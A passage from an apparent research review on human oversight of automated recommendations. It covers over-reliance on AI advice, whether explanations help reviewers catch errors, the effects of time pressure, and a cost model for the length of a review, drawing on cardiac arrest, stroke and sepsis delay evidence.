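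The experiment is also limited because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so they couldn't contain any clue that a dose was dangerous. The doctors had no way of knowing this, so the experiment still shows something about whether alarmed doctors turn to explanations on their own initiative. But a doctor who glanced at an explanation, found nothing odd and moved on was behaving sensibly. The result can't show what would have happened if the explanation had contained a visible flaw.

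The doctors probably recognised the unsafe advice by comparing it with the dose they had just chosen themselves, which would explain why they did not need to return to the chart. The unsafe doses were also extreme. In one case the system recommended a large increase in the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking. A doctor would hardly need an explanation to object to that. Doctors would probably catch a smaller share of doses that were only somewhat wrong.

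Asking doctors what helped them can't replace such measurements. On average, they rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings for each kind of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

The best evidence that explanations help comes from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is largely a choice about how much effort to make. A person can solve the problem herself, check the software's answer or accept it. Accepting takes no effort, so she will check only if the gain is worth the effort of checking.

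Vasconcelos and colleagues believe that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took almost as much effort as doing the task. Suppose a maze takes 60 seconds to solve. If the explanation takes 55 seconds to check, checking saves little time, and a tired person may neither check it nor solve the maze. If it takes 10 seconds, checking becomes attractive. In one of the earlier experiments, people estimated a meal's calories from a photograph, and the explanation listed the calories of each ingredient. Judging every item on the list takes about as much effort as judging the meal.

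They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. As in Fok and Weld's example, the explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit, and were more accurate overall. On the 10-by-10 mazes the path made no difference, as the researchers had predicted, because anyone can solve such a small maze. They had also predicted a benefit on the 25-by-25 mazes but found none. The theory correctly predicts that explanations help more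 on harder tasks, but it doesn't specify how hard a task has to be before they help.

The next two experiments changed the explanation instead of the maze. Some participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up..."), which they had to trace themselves. Other versions made errors more obvious, for instance by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more. In the fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more for correct answers.

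Suppose, as a simplification, that 20% of suggestions are wrong, a check exposes every error and a correct answer earns 50 cents. A check is then worth about 10 cents on average, and doubling the reward doubles the value of a check. But if only 1% of suggestions are wrong, a check is worth half a cent, and many people will reasonably stop checking. By this reasoning, reviewers become less careful as the software improves, unless checking also becomes easier or the stakes rise. In an emergency, the stakes are very high for the patient, but the reviewer may not feel them after many routine calls.

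The mazes are close to an ideal case for explanations, because the path always revealed the error, anyone could recognise a wall, and the participants had practised with feedback. The heat maps and patient features offered no comparable shortcut. A doctor who distrusts a highlighted X-ray still has to read the X-ray, and a list of four facts about a depressed patient doesn't make it much quicker to work out which drug is best. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability, but the medical experiments didn't vary how hard the advice was to check, so they can't confirm that this difficulty caused their results.

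### Why the results differ

The kind of error probably matters as much as the explanation. The intensive-care doctors caught 83% of wrong recommendations, but the catch rate was far lower in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), even though all the participants were specialists in emergency medicine or infectious diseases. Ten clinicians each reviewed 10 predictions of whether a COVID-19 patient should be in hospital or at home. Half of the predictions were wrong. The software explained its predictions in three ways.

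The clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86 of the 100 reviews. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, so they caught at most 14 (28%). This study had no comparison without explanations either, so the explanations may have made no difference. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Some of those decisions were surely debatable, and a borderline admission is much harder to reject than a massive overdose.

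Participants also had different reasons to trust the software. The radiologists first saw 10 correct suggestions in a row. Bergomi and colleagues also showed the correct predictions first. In the maze experiments, people saw the AI make mistakes during training and learned straight away that they were mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that clinicians couldn't form an opinion of any one system. Given these differences, it isn't surprising that the radiologists followed their software closely while the psychiatrists largely ignored theirs.

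An average also depends on how many wrong predictions the researchers include. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a standard prediction without heat maps raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and a biased one lowered it by 11.3, so the software would lower average accuracy once more than roughly 20% of its predictions were biased. With heat maps, the same calculation gives about 33%. These estimates are too uncertain to rely on the difference between the two thresholds, but they show that the same explanations could accompany a net benefit in one study and a net loss in another simply because the researchers chose a different mix of cases.

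### Faster agreement and slower disagreement

An explanation can also change how long people spend on a decision. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) studied CORONET, a real tool that helps staff decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other health professionals made decisions about 10 invented patients, with no time limit. For the first five, they saw only the tool's score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a chart that placed the patient among earlier ones and a bar chart of the features that had contributed to the score.

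Each set included one patient whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home. Both patients needed admission because of their recent chemotherapy, but the tool considers only the severity of COVID-19. Of the 23 participants, 8 overrode the tool when it gave no explanation and 12 did when it gave one.

The rise in the catch rate from 35% to 52% looks encouraging, but it comes from one patient in each condition and a difference of four people. Because everyone saw the cases in the same order, the second patient's need for admission may have been easier to recognise, or the participants may have become more careful by then.

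When participants agreed with the tool, they took a median of 48 seconds without an explanation and 38 seconds with one. Wysocki and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people who already agreed, so they stopped thinking sooner. Practice could also have caused the drop, because the explained cases always came second. But practice should also have made participants faster when they disagreed with the tool, and they seemed to get slower, from 61 seconds to 84, though that increase could be due to chance.

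If the pattern is real, an explanation saves time mainly for reviewers who are about to approve the tool's advice, including when that advice is wrong. Reviewers who saw the explanation and overruled the tool typically took nearly 90 seconds, while the dispatcher's hold lasts only 30.

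## What does time pressure do to the check?

A short deadline can lower the catch rate by making the reviewer worse at telling wrong decisions from right ones, or by making her readier to accept whatever the software proposes. What to do next depends on which has happened, because a warning to be more careful might make her less ready to accept proposals but can't supply evidence that she had no time to look at.

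### Sensitivity and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two effects. It assumes that every ranking arouses some degree of suspicion in the dispatcher, that wrong rankings arouse more of it on average, and that she rejects a ranking when her suspicion passes a cut-off. Her sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong rankings arouse and the average for right ones. The usual estimate is

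d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-rejection rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A dispatcher who catches 80% of wrong rankings and rejects 10% of right ones therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. If she rejected right and wrong rankings equally often, her d′ would be 0.

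Suppose she reviews 1,000 non-urgent rankings, of which 50 are wrong, and a tighter deadline reduces her catch rate to 60%.

| | Catch rate | Wrong-rejection rate | d′ | Urgent calls caught | Unnecessary ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 40 | 95 |
| Hurried and readier to accept | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 30 | 38 |
| Hurried and worse at discriminating | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 30 | 190 |

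In the second row, she can still tell right from wrong almost as well as before, but she needs to be more suspicious before she rejects a ranking. In the third row, she misses as many urgent calls as in the second and sends twice as many unnecessary ambulances as she did with enough time. A companion measure, c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrong-rejection rate)], gives the position of her cut-off, and a higher value means she is more ready to accept a ranking. It is 0.22 in the first row, 0.75 in the second and 0.29 in the third.

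### Why hurrying can cause both effects

People in a hurry seem to decide on less evidence. *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions* (2023) examined decisions made without automated advice. Speed lowered the amount of information people needed before deciding, but it didn't change how fast they processed information or which answer they leaned towards at the start. Similarly, in a four-month airport study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, baggage screeners with a high workload inspected X-ray images faster and found a smaller share of the targets.

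Deciding on less evidence would by itself make a reviewer less sensitive, since a small amount of evidence is misleading more often than a large amount. It can also make her more likely to accept if the software's recommendation gives her an initial leaning that way. Suppose the recommendation starts her at +2 on a scale where she accepts at +10 and rejects at −10, and each piece of evidence moves her one point up or down. If the evidence is useless, so that it is equally likely to move her either way, she will accept 60% of the time (12/20). If she is in a hurry and settles for +5 or −5, she will accept 70% of the time (7/10).

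Anchoring, the pull of a first impression, helps explain two seemingly conflicting experiments summarised in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). When Rastogi and colleagues gave people a software prediction at the start of each task, participants were better at moving away from wrong predictions if they had more time. When Cao and colleagues asked people for their own answer before showing the software's, extra time made participants more likely to give up their answer and accept the recommendation.

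In both cases, people with less time stayed closer to whatever had come first. A deadline may therefore have opposite effects on two reviewers of the same ranking. A dispatcher who has heard the call may stick to her own impression, while a supervisor who first sees the call as a line marked "non-urgent" may stick to the ranking. However, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, add that reliance on the software didn't consistently increase when Cao and colleagues shortened the time people had before their first answer.

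### Twelve seconds or twenty-five

A clearer explanation might make up for a shorter deadline. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of a series of missions. An automated aid recommended one, and participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject its advice. The study also varied the aid's transparency, meaning how much of its reasoning and expected results it displayed.

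*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes the task in more detail. The better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and each mission weights these three measures differently. Conditions on the route, such as rain, can change the figures. With low transparency, the screen shows how the aid weighted the three measures. With high transparency, it also shows how the aid calculated its figures, which conditions it took into account and what effect it expected them to have.

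Suppose travel time has most of the weight. The first vehicle needs 20 minutes and the second needs 25, but rain on the first vehicle's route adds 10 minutes, so the second is better. If the aid overlooks the rain, it recommends the first vehicle, and the detailed display shows a travel time of 20 minutes with no rain symbol. The explanation is faithful and the mistake is visible, but the participant has to compare the display with the map to notice that the rain is missing.

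Participants judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25, and found the work more demanding. Higher transparency improved their accuracy and increased their trust in the aid, but it didn't reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. That seems plausible, because someone without time to look at the map can't tell that a symbol is missing from the display.

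The improvement in accuracy is also less reassuring than it sounds because, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, it came mainly from participants accepting more of the right advice. High transparency in the deadline experiment increased their sensitivity, but it also made them more inclined to agree with the aid. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which pooled six experiments with versions of this task. On average, high transparency increased sensitivity, but participants did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice.

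Sensitivity (d′) can improve without a higher catch rate because it also depends on the wrong-rejection rate. If a dispatcher's catch rate stays at 60% while her wrong-rejection rate falls from 10% to 4%, her d′ rises from 1.5 to 2.0. She sends 57 fewer unnecessary ambulances per 950 right rankings, but she catches no more urgent calls. An emergency service that adds explanations to protect patients from wrong rankings should therefore check the catch rate separately, even when sensitivity has improved.

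### Faster answers and more over-reliance

Swaroop and colleagues instead studied whether people should see the software's advice before or after they form their own view. Lay participants treated sick aliens, each with a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. A wrong medicine scored 0, a suitable one 0.5 and the best one 1. The software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a merely suitable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, and participants could check this against the rules.

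One group of participants got the recommendation and explanation at the start, a second got them only after giving their own answer, a third got a random mixture that included puzzles with no advice, and a fourth never got advice. To create time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues put two clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. Participants could still answer after the 60 seconds ran out.

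In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the clocks. Over-reliance, which here includes accepting a merely suitable medicine, rose only from 51% to 56% in the group that saw the advice first, and that could be chance. But the comparison was flawed because people kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, so the later blocks without clocks were not free of time pressure. If staff behave the same way, habits from busy nights could persist on quiet ones.

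The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning each of 316 people to work either with or without clocks for a single 20-minute block.

| | Score without / with clocks | Seconds per alien without / with clocks | Over-reliance without / with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | n/a |
| Advice first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
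| Mixture | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

With the clocks running, people who saw the advice first were faster and over-relied on it more than the other two assisted groups, but the three groups' scores were too similar to tell apart. Without clocks, the three groups didn't differ significantly in speed, over-reliance or score.

The average score fell by only 0.03 even though over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points, because people can over-rely only when the software doesn't recommend the best medicine. That happened 40% of the time, so the rise affected about 7% of all answers. About half of the recommendations that weren't the best still earned half marks. In an emergency service, the software would presumably be wrong less often, so it would be even harder to tell from average accuracy that reviewers were missing more of its mistakes.

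Relying more on the software was a reasonable response to time pressure. Under pressure, people without advice scored only 0.51, while the software alone scored about 0.70. People who know their judgement suffers when they hurry have good reason to accept more advice, even though they will also accept more bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues also found that over-reliance varied consistently from person to person. The half of participants who over-relied least did better than the software alone even under time pressure, but the other half did not.

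Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so neither experiment shows whether the explanation increased over-reliance, reduced it or made no difference.

### When the software is better than the reviewer

Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, also found that advice can protect performance under pressure. Participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure reduced their sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had the aid.

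However, sensitivity in this experiment measures how well the person and aid together told images with a target from images without one, not how well the person told the aid's right advice from its wrong advice. Someone who accepts everything from an excellent aid will have an excellent joint result without checking anything. The participants seemed to do something like this, since they searched less when they had the aid and also when they had less time. The joint result was always worse than the aid's alone, so their interventions did more harm than good overall.

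An aid doesn't always offer this protection. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment by Rieger and Manzey, in which people had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Time pressure affected performance with and without an aid, and participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations.

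### Explanations and pay under a 30-second limit

The experiments described so far either had no explanation or gave one to everybody who received advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) varied both the explanation and the pressure. They asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the software's verdict and could then change their answer. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict, and a third saw a rationale written by ChatGPT.

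Each participant worked under three pay schemes. In the basic scheme, a correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people slower without making them much more accurate. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. The time limit reduced accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. It also made people hurry more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds per review when they could have used 30.

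Haduong and Smith think the time limit led people to rely more on the software, and one participant reported this. But their other measures don't quite fit this explanation. They measured how often people with a wrong answer switched after right advice, and how often people with a right answer kept it after wrong advice. If people had only become more willing to accept advice, the first rate would have risen and the second would have fallen. In both groups with explanations, both rates fell, which looks more like people getting worse at telling right advice from wrong. These changes are less certain than the fall in accuracy, because the type of pressure wasn't a statistically significant predictor of either rate.

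ChatGPT's rationales seemed to help people use the advice when there was no extra pressure, but this benefit disappeared under the time limit. The same may not be true of written explanations in general. ChatGPT could have written a rationale for either verdict, so these rationales didn't show how the software had reached its own. People are also right only about 55% of the time on this task without help, so participants had very little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

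### Trauma clinicians who had already decided

Mastrianni and colleagues tested clinicians trained for emergencies. The 35 participants included surgeons, emergency doctors and intensive-care doctors from six American health systems. Each heard 12 cases of injured children, based on real patients, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. After excluding one participant who had technical problems, the researchers analysed 816 decisions by 34 clinicians.

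For each case, clinicians heard a recording of about a minute and a half that gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, as a trauma leader would hear them at the foot of the bed. They could answer at any point during the recording or in the 30 seconds after it. For three cases they had no support. For another three, a screen listed the findings as they were read out and marked the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the screen also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment when the recording ended. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

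Clinicians were right more often with both information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). An improvement of that size would raise a clinician's accuracy from 50% to 64%. Information alone had an odds ratio of 1.26, which could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of support. Neither kind made clinicians slower.

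The recommendation probably explains only part of the benefit. In a third of the decisions that came with one (134 of 408), the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. In only 16 did a clinician change a wrong answer to a right one after seeing it. In the recommendation cases, 64% of the final answers chosen while the recording was still playing were right, compared with 55% in the cases with information alone, although the screens offered the same kind of help up to that point. Some of that gap may arise because the 64% excludes early mistakes that clinicians later corrected, but there were too few corrections to account for all of it. Chance may also have contributed.

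What happened with the 102 wrong recommendations is more informative for a check before action.

| What the clinician did | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Moved on before the recommendation appeared | 31 |
| Had already chosen the right answer and kept it | 29 |
| Had already chosen the wrong answer and kept it | 26 |
| Changed from the right answer to the wrong one | 2 |
| Changed from the wrong answer to the right one | 1 |
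| First answered after seeing the recommendation, and was right | 6 |
| First answered after seeing the recommendation, and was wrong | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 1 |

Clinicians gave 70 answers after seeing a wrong recommendation, and 34 of those answers matched it. By the usual definition, that is an over-reliance rate of 49%. But in 26 of the 34 cases, the clinician had made the same mistake before the recommendation appeared. The recommendations can therefore have caused at most 8 wrong answers, and some of those clinicians might have chosen the wrong treatment anyway. Clinicians who had already chosen the right answer kept it in 29 of 31 cases.

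So these clinicians were hard to mislead once they had made up their minds, as the work on anchoring would predict. But they often did so early. For about half of the decisions, they chose a first answer after the ambulance report and first vital signs, before hearing any examination findings, and they changed their answers in only 11% of all decisions. By the time an explanation appears at the end of such a process, the reviewer will often have stopped looking for reasons.

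The study did not isolate the effect of an explanation, because every recommendation came with supporting information. Everyone also worked under the same kind of time limit, so the results don't show how clinicians would have used the advice with more time.

### How far the results carry over to emergency staff

Most of the evidence on deadlines comes from students and people recruited online doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. The participants in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* were still getting better at choosing vehicles when the experiment ended. Experienced dispatchers already know what a dangerous call sounds like, so they may need less time to notice a bad ranking. But they can also be too quick to recognise a familiar pattern, and the trauma clinicians' early answers were often wrong.

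In the experiments with aliens and vehicles, participants also had everything they needed to find the right answer on the screen, which is rare in an emergency. A dispatcher may have to question the caller, and hurrying won't make the caller answer faster. In that respect, the experiments may underestimate the harm of a short deadline.

Higher stakes could make professionals more careful. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could accept a small penalty to verify an aid's advice with a calculator. When mistakes carried a larger penalty, they verified more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. Greater transparency made them verify less and did not make their decisions more accurate. The experiment didn't vary the deadline, so it can't show whether people would still verify advice with only a few seconds left.

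Professional training doesn't remove every effect of hurrying either. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average sense of responsibility was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4. It was also lower with AI advice (69.1) than without it (75.2). These differences are small, and the researchers don't report how often participants followed wrong advice. But the differences are a reason for concern about systems that propose sending armed police, because the reviewer is supposed to take responsibility for the decision.

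The time limits are the hardest results to apply to other tasks. Twelve seconds was short for comparing two vehicles on three measures, but a dispatcher who has just heard a woman talk about her elderly mother needs only a moment to see that the age on the screen is wrong. If the dispatcher has to find out whether a child fainted before the chest pain began, 12 seconds may not be enough to ask and hear the answer.

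## How long should a review last?

A longer review gives the dispatcher time to ask a question and hear the answer, but it also delays correct decisions. The best length depends on how quickly she finds mistakes and how much harm the delay causes.

### A simple model

Suppose hospital software proposes an emergency drug for unconscious patients, and a doctor must approve each proposal before a pump delivers the drug. The drug saves lives when the proposal is right and kills when it is wrong. Compared with giving the drug at once, the average gain from reviewing a proposal for t seconds is

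B(t) = p·d(t)·W − (1 − p)·f·R − (1 − p)·c·t

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of proposals that are wrong | 0.05 |
| d(t) | Catch rate after a review of t seconds | Rises with t |
| W | Harm avoided by each catch | 100 |
| f | Wrong-rejection rate | 0 |
| R | Harm done by each wrong rejection | 50 |
| c | Delay cost per second, for a patient who needs the drug | 0.05 |

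On this scale, one death equals 100 units of harm. A delay that adds 0.05 units of harm per second therefore lowers the patient's chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points each second. The first term of the formula is the benefit of catching wrong proposals, the second is the harm from rejecting right ones, and the third is the harm from delaying right ones.

The catch rate needs a formula of its own:

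d(t) = D(1 − e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

Here t₀ is the time the doctor needs to read the screen, during which she catches nothing. D is the catch rate she would reach with unlimited time, and τ is how many seconds of checking she needs, after reading, to reach 63% of D. This curve is assumed rather than measured. It reflects the idea that a reviewer finds the obvious mistakes first and then needs longer to find each further one.

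With D = 0.8, t₀ = 5 seconds and τ = 20 seconds, the doctor catches 51% of wrong proposals in 25 seconds and 69% in 45. She should continue for as long as another second gains more than it costs. At time t, another second gains (p·D·W/τ)·e^(−(t − t₀)/τ) and costs (1 − p)·c. These are equal at

t* = t₀ + τ·ln[p·D·W / ((1 − p)·c·τ)]

When she has just finished reading, another second gains 0.20 and loses 0.0475. The gain shrinks to match the loss after about 34 seconds, so that is the best time to stop. B is then about 1.4.

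Of every 1,000 proposals, 50 are wrong, and a 34-second review catches about 30 of them. But about 16 of the 950 patients who needed the drug die because of the wait, so the reviews save about 14 lives on balance.

The formula for t* gives the best length for a review, but a review is worthwhile only if B(t*) is positive.

| What changes | Best review time | B at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 s | 1.4 |
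| Delay costs four times as much (c = 0.2) | 6 s | −0.9 |
| The doctor finds errors twice as fast (τ = 10) | 26 s | 2.3 |
| The doctor rejects 5% of right proposals (f = 0.05) | 34 s | −0.9 |

When delay is four times as harmful, a six-second review does more harm than good because the doctor spends five of those seconds reading and catches only 4% of the errors. She should give the drug at once. Review stops being worthwhile when the harm from delay reaches about 0.11. Just below that level, the best review still lasts about 18 seconds. A quick glance is therefore never the best choice in this example, because reading delays treatment and leaves almost no time for checking.

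Wrong rejections can also cancel the whole gain. If the doctor rejects 5% of right proposals, those rejections lose 2.4 units on average, more than the 1.4 she gains from the review. Even 3% would bring the gain to about zero. The intensive-care doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. Here, that rate would do far more harm than the review does good, but R depends on what happens after a rejection. If the doctor gives a similar dose herself a moment later, a wrong rejection does little harm.

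### What an explanation is worth in seconds

An explanation can shorten the search for errors, but the doctor has to read it first. Suppose it cuts τ from 20 to 10 seconds and adds five seconds of reading. The best review then takes 31 seconds and B is 2.0, compared with 1.4 without the explanation. The explanation would remain worthwhile with up to about 17 seconds of extra reading.

That assumes the explanation doesn't make the doctor more willing to accept wrong proposals. If it halves τ but also lowers D from 80% to 60%, because some of its reasons sound convincing even when the proposal is wrong, B goes back to 1.4 even without any extra reading. The doctor would finish about 10 seconds sooner but catch fewer errors, and a hospital that measured only speed would count this as a success.

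### Comparing a reviewer with the alternatives

The model extends a test that Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test requires the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and how common failures are. The better detector is the one with the higher expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

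Here, a failure is a wrong proposal. If one detector has catch rate d₁ and wrong-rejection rate f₁, and another has d₂ and f₂, the first is better when

p·W·(d₁ − d₂) > (1 − p)·R·(f₁ − f₂)

Acting without review is like using a detector that never flags anything, so d₂ and f₂ are both zero. The test is then whether p·d·W is greater than (1 − p)·f·R, which is the same as whether B is positive when waiting does no harm. The review-time model adds the harm from waiting and allows the catch rate to rise with time.

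Sheridan and Parasuraman also suggest using the method to compare modes of automation. For example, a second program might check each proposal in one second, catching 40% of the wrong ones and rejecting 1% of the right ones. The doctor catches 61% of the wrong ones, but the program's B would be about 1.5, slightly better than her 1.4, so a faster check can compete with one that catches more errors when every second matters.

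### The cost of delay in cardiac arrest

The invented delay cost of 0.05 is realistic for some cardiac arrests. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,723 Dutch patients with a witnessed collapse and ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that an electric shock can end. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower chance of leaving hospital alive (95% confidence interval 5% to 7%). About half the patients survived, so this relative drop of 6% is about 3 percentage points a minute, or 0.05 percentage points a second. If the delay caused the whole difference, a 30-second hold would mean about 1.5 more deaths per 100 such patients.

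The study was observational, so the longer wait itself may not have caused the difference in outcomes. Stieglis and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, location and whether the patient received CPR before the ambulance came, but patients who waited longer may have differed in other ways. The figure also applies only to cardiac arrests that a shock can treat, which are roughly 10% to 40% of the total.

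According to *Cardiac Arrest*, a widely stated rule is that survival falls by about 10% for every minute without intervention. This may be higher than the Dutch figure partly because 84% of the Dutch patients received CPR before the ambulance arrived. The rule is ambiguous. If it means 10% of a 50% chance, each second of delay lowers the chance of survival by about 0.08 percentage points, and the doctor's review is still worthwhile. If it means 10 percentage points, each second lowers it by about 0.17 points, and she should give the drug at once.

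The harm from a delay also varies. According to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, cell injury begins 60 to 90 seconds after circulation stops, and irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes without CPR. A hold that also delays the dispatcher's CPR instructions would therefore do more damage than one that delays only the ambulance.

The 34-second figure from the drug example doesn't apply to a dispatcher checking whether a call really is a cardiac arrest. A wrong proposal in the drug example is fatal, whereas software that wrongly ranks a call as a cardiac arrest usually causes an unnecessary ambulance trip. If such a trip does 5 units of harm, for instance because the crew reaches someone else late, another second of checking prevents at most 0.01 units of harm and causes 0.0475, so no length of review is worthwhile.

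The reverse is true of the non-urgent ranking given to the man with chest pain and a heavy arm in the first example. If that ranking is wrong, he could die, but a caller who really does have indigestion loses almost nothing by waiting another 30 seconds for a place in a two-hour callback queue. The harm from a delay depends on which decision the dispatcher is holding, so one deadline for all rankings makes little sense.

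### Stroke: which checks are worth waiting for

Each second of delay does much less harm in a stroke. Legere, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)*, combined five studies of thrombectomy, in which a doctor removes the clot through a blood vessel. Each hour saved in the first six hours raised a patient's odds of living independently three months later by 22% to 25%. In the three studies that reported the benefit in percentage points, it ranged from 4.1 to 5.5 per hour, and an earlier meta-analysis found 3.4.

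If 100 units of harm now stand for one patient's loss of independence, these estimates put c, the harm added by each second of delay, at 0.0009 to 0.0015 units. With the other values from the drug example, the best review lasts 104 to 113 seconds. Uncertainty about c hardly affects this result, because c is inside a logarithm. When τ is 20, doubling c shortens the best review by only about 14 seconds.

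The harm from delay also depends on when the patient arrives. One study in the meta-analysis found a clear effect of delay in the first six hours but no clear effect between 6 and 24 hours. Doctors had probably selected the later patients because their brains were surviving the blockage unusually well. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* cites another estimate that each hour of delay lowers the odds of a better outcome by 16%. The confidence interval is wide, from 7% to 24%, even though the estimate covers only patients whose blood flow doctors had largely restored.

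Stroke guidelines already distinguish checks that are worth a delay from checks that are not. The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran et al., 2026) recommends a brain scan before any treatment to reopen a blocked vessel, because the scan can rule out bleeding in the brain. It also recommends that hospitals do the scan quickly, for example within 25 minutes. But when doctors suspect a blockage in a large vessel, it advises them not to delay imaging the vessels to wait for a creatinine test, which measures kidney function. In the model's terms, p·W is large enough to justify waiting for the brain scan but not for the creatinine test.

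Doctors face a similar choice about stroke mimics, conditions that look like a stroke. Chaudhary, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on clot-dissolving drugs in *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke*. To get one additional good outcome, doctors need to treat about 5 patients if they start within 90 minutes, but about 15 if they start between 3 and 4.5 hours. The share of wrong decisions to treat may be considerable, but each usually does little damage, because patients with mimics who receive the drug rarely suffer serious bleeding in the brain. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that waiting to exclude a mimic harms the majority, who do have a stroke, to prevent a small harm to the rest.

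A review also adds no delay if it happens while the patient would be waiting anyway. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a Helsinki hospital that cut its median delay to 20 minutes, partly by doing several steps at once. A doctor there gathers missing information during the scan. The t in the model should therefore count only the seconds a review adds before treatment, which may be fewer than the seconds the reviewer spends.

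### Sepsis: an uncertain cost

The evidence on sepsis is less consistent. *The early antibiotic therapy in septic patients* cites research by Kumar and colleagues in which survival fell by 7.6% for each hour that antibiotics were delayed. But *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, a study of 2,215 patients, found no effect of an hour's delay on the odds of death (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.03).

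The effect of delay is hard to measure partly because patients who get antibiotics late differ from those who get them early. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, Hsieh, Chiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 15,317 patients at a hospital in Taiwan. Of those treated within an hour, 35.9% died, compared with 47.4% of those treated later. But the late group included more patients with septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. After adjustment for this and other differences, early treatment was associated with a risk of death only about 6% lower. The risk rose more noticeably after about three hours, so the first hour of waiting may do less harm than the fourth.

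Delay seems riskier for some patients than for others. In *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, antibiotics within an hour were associated with 34% lower odds of death among patients in shock. Among patients without shock, the odds were 15% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

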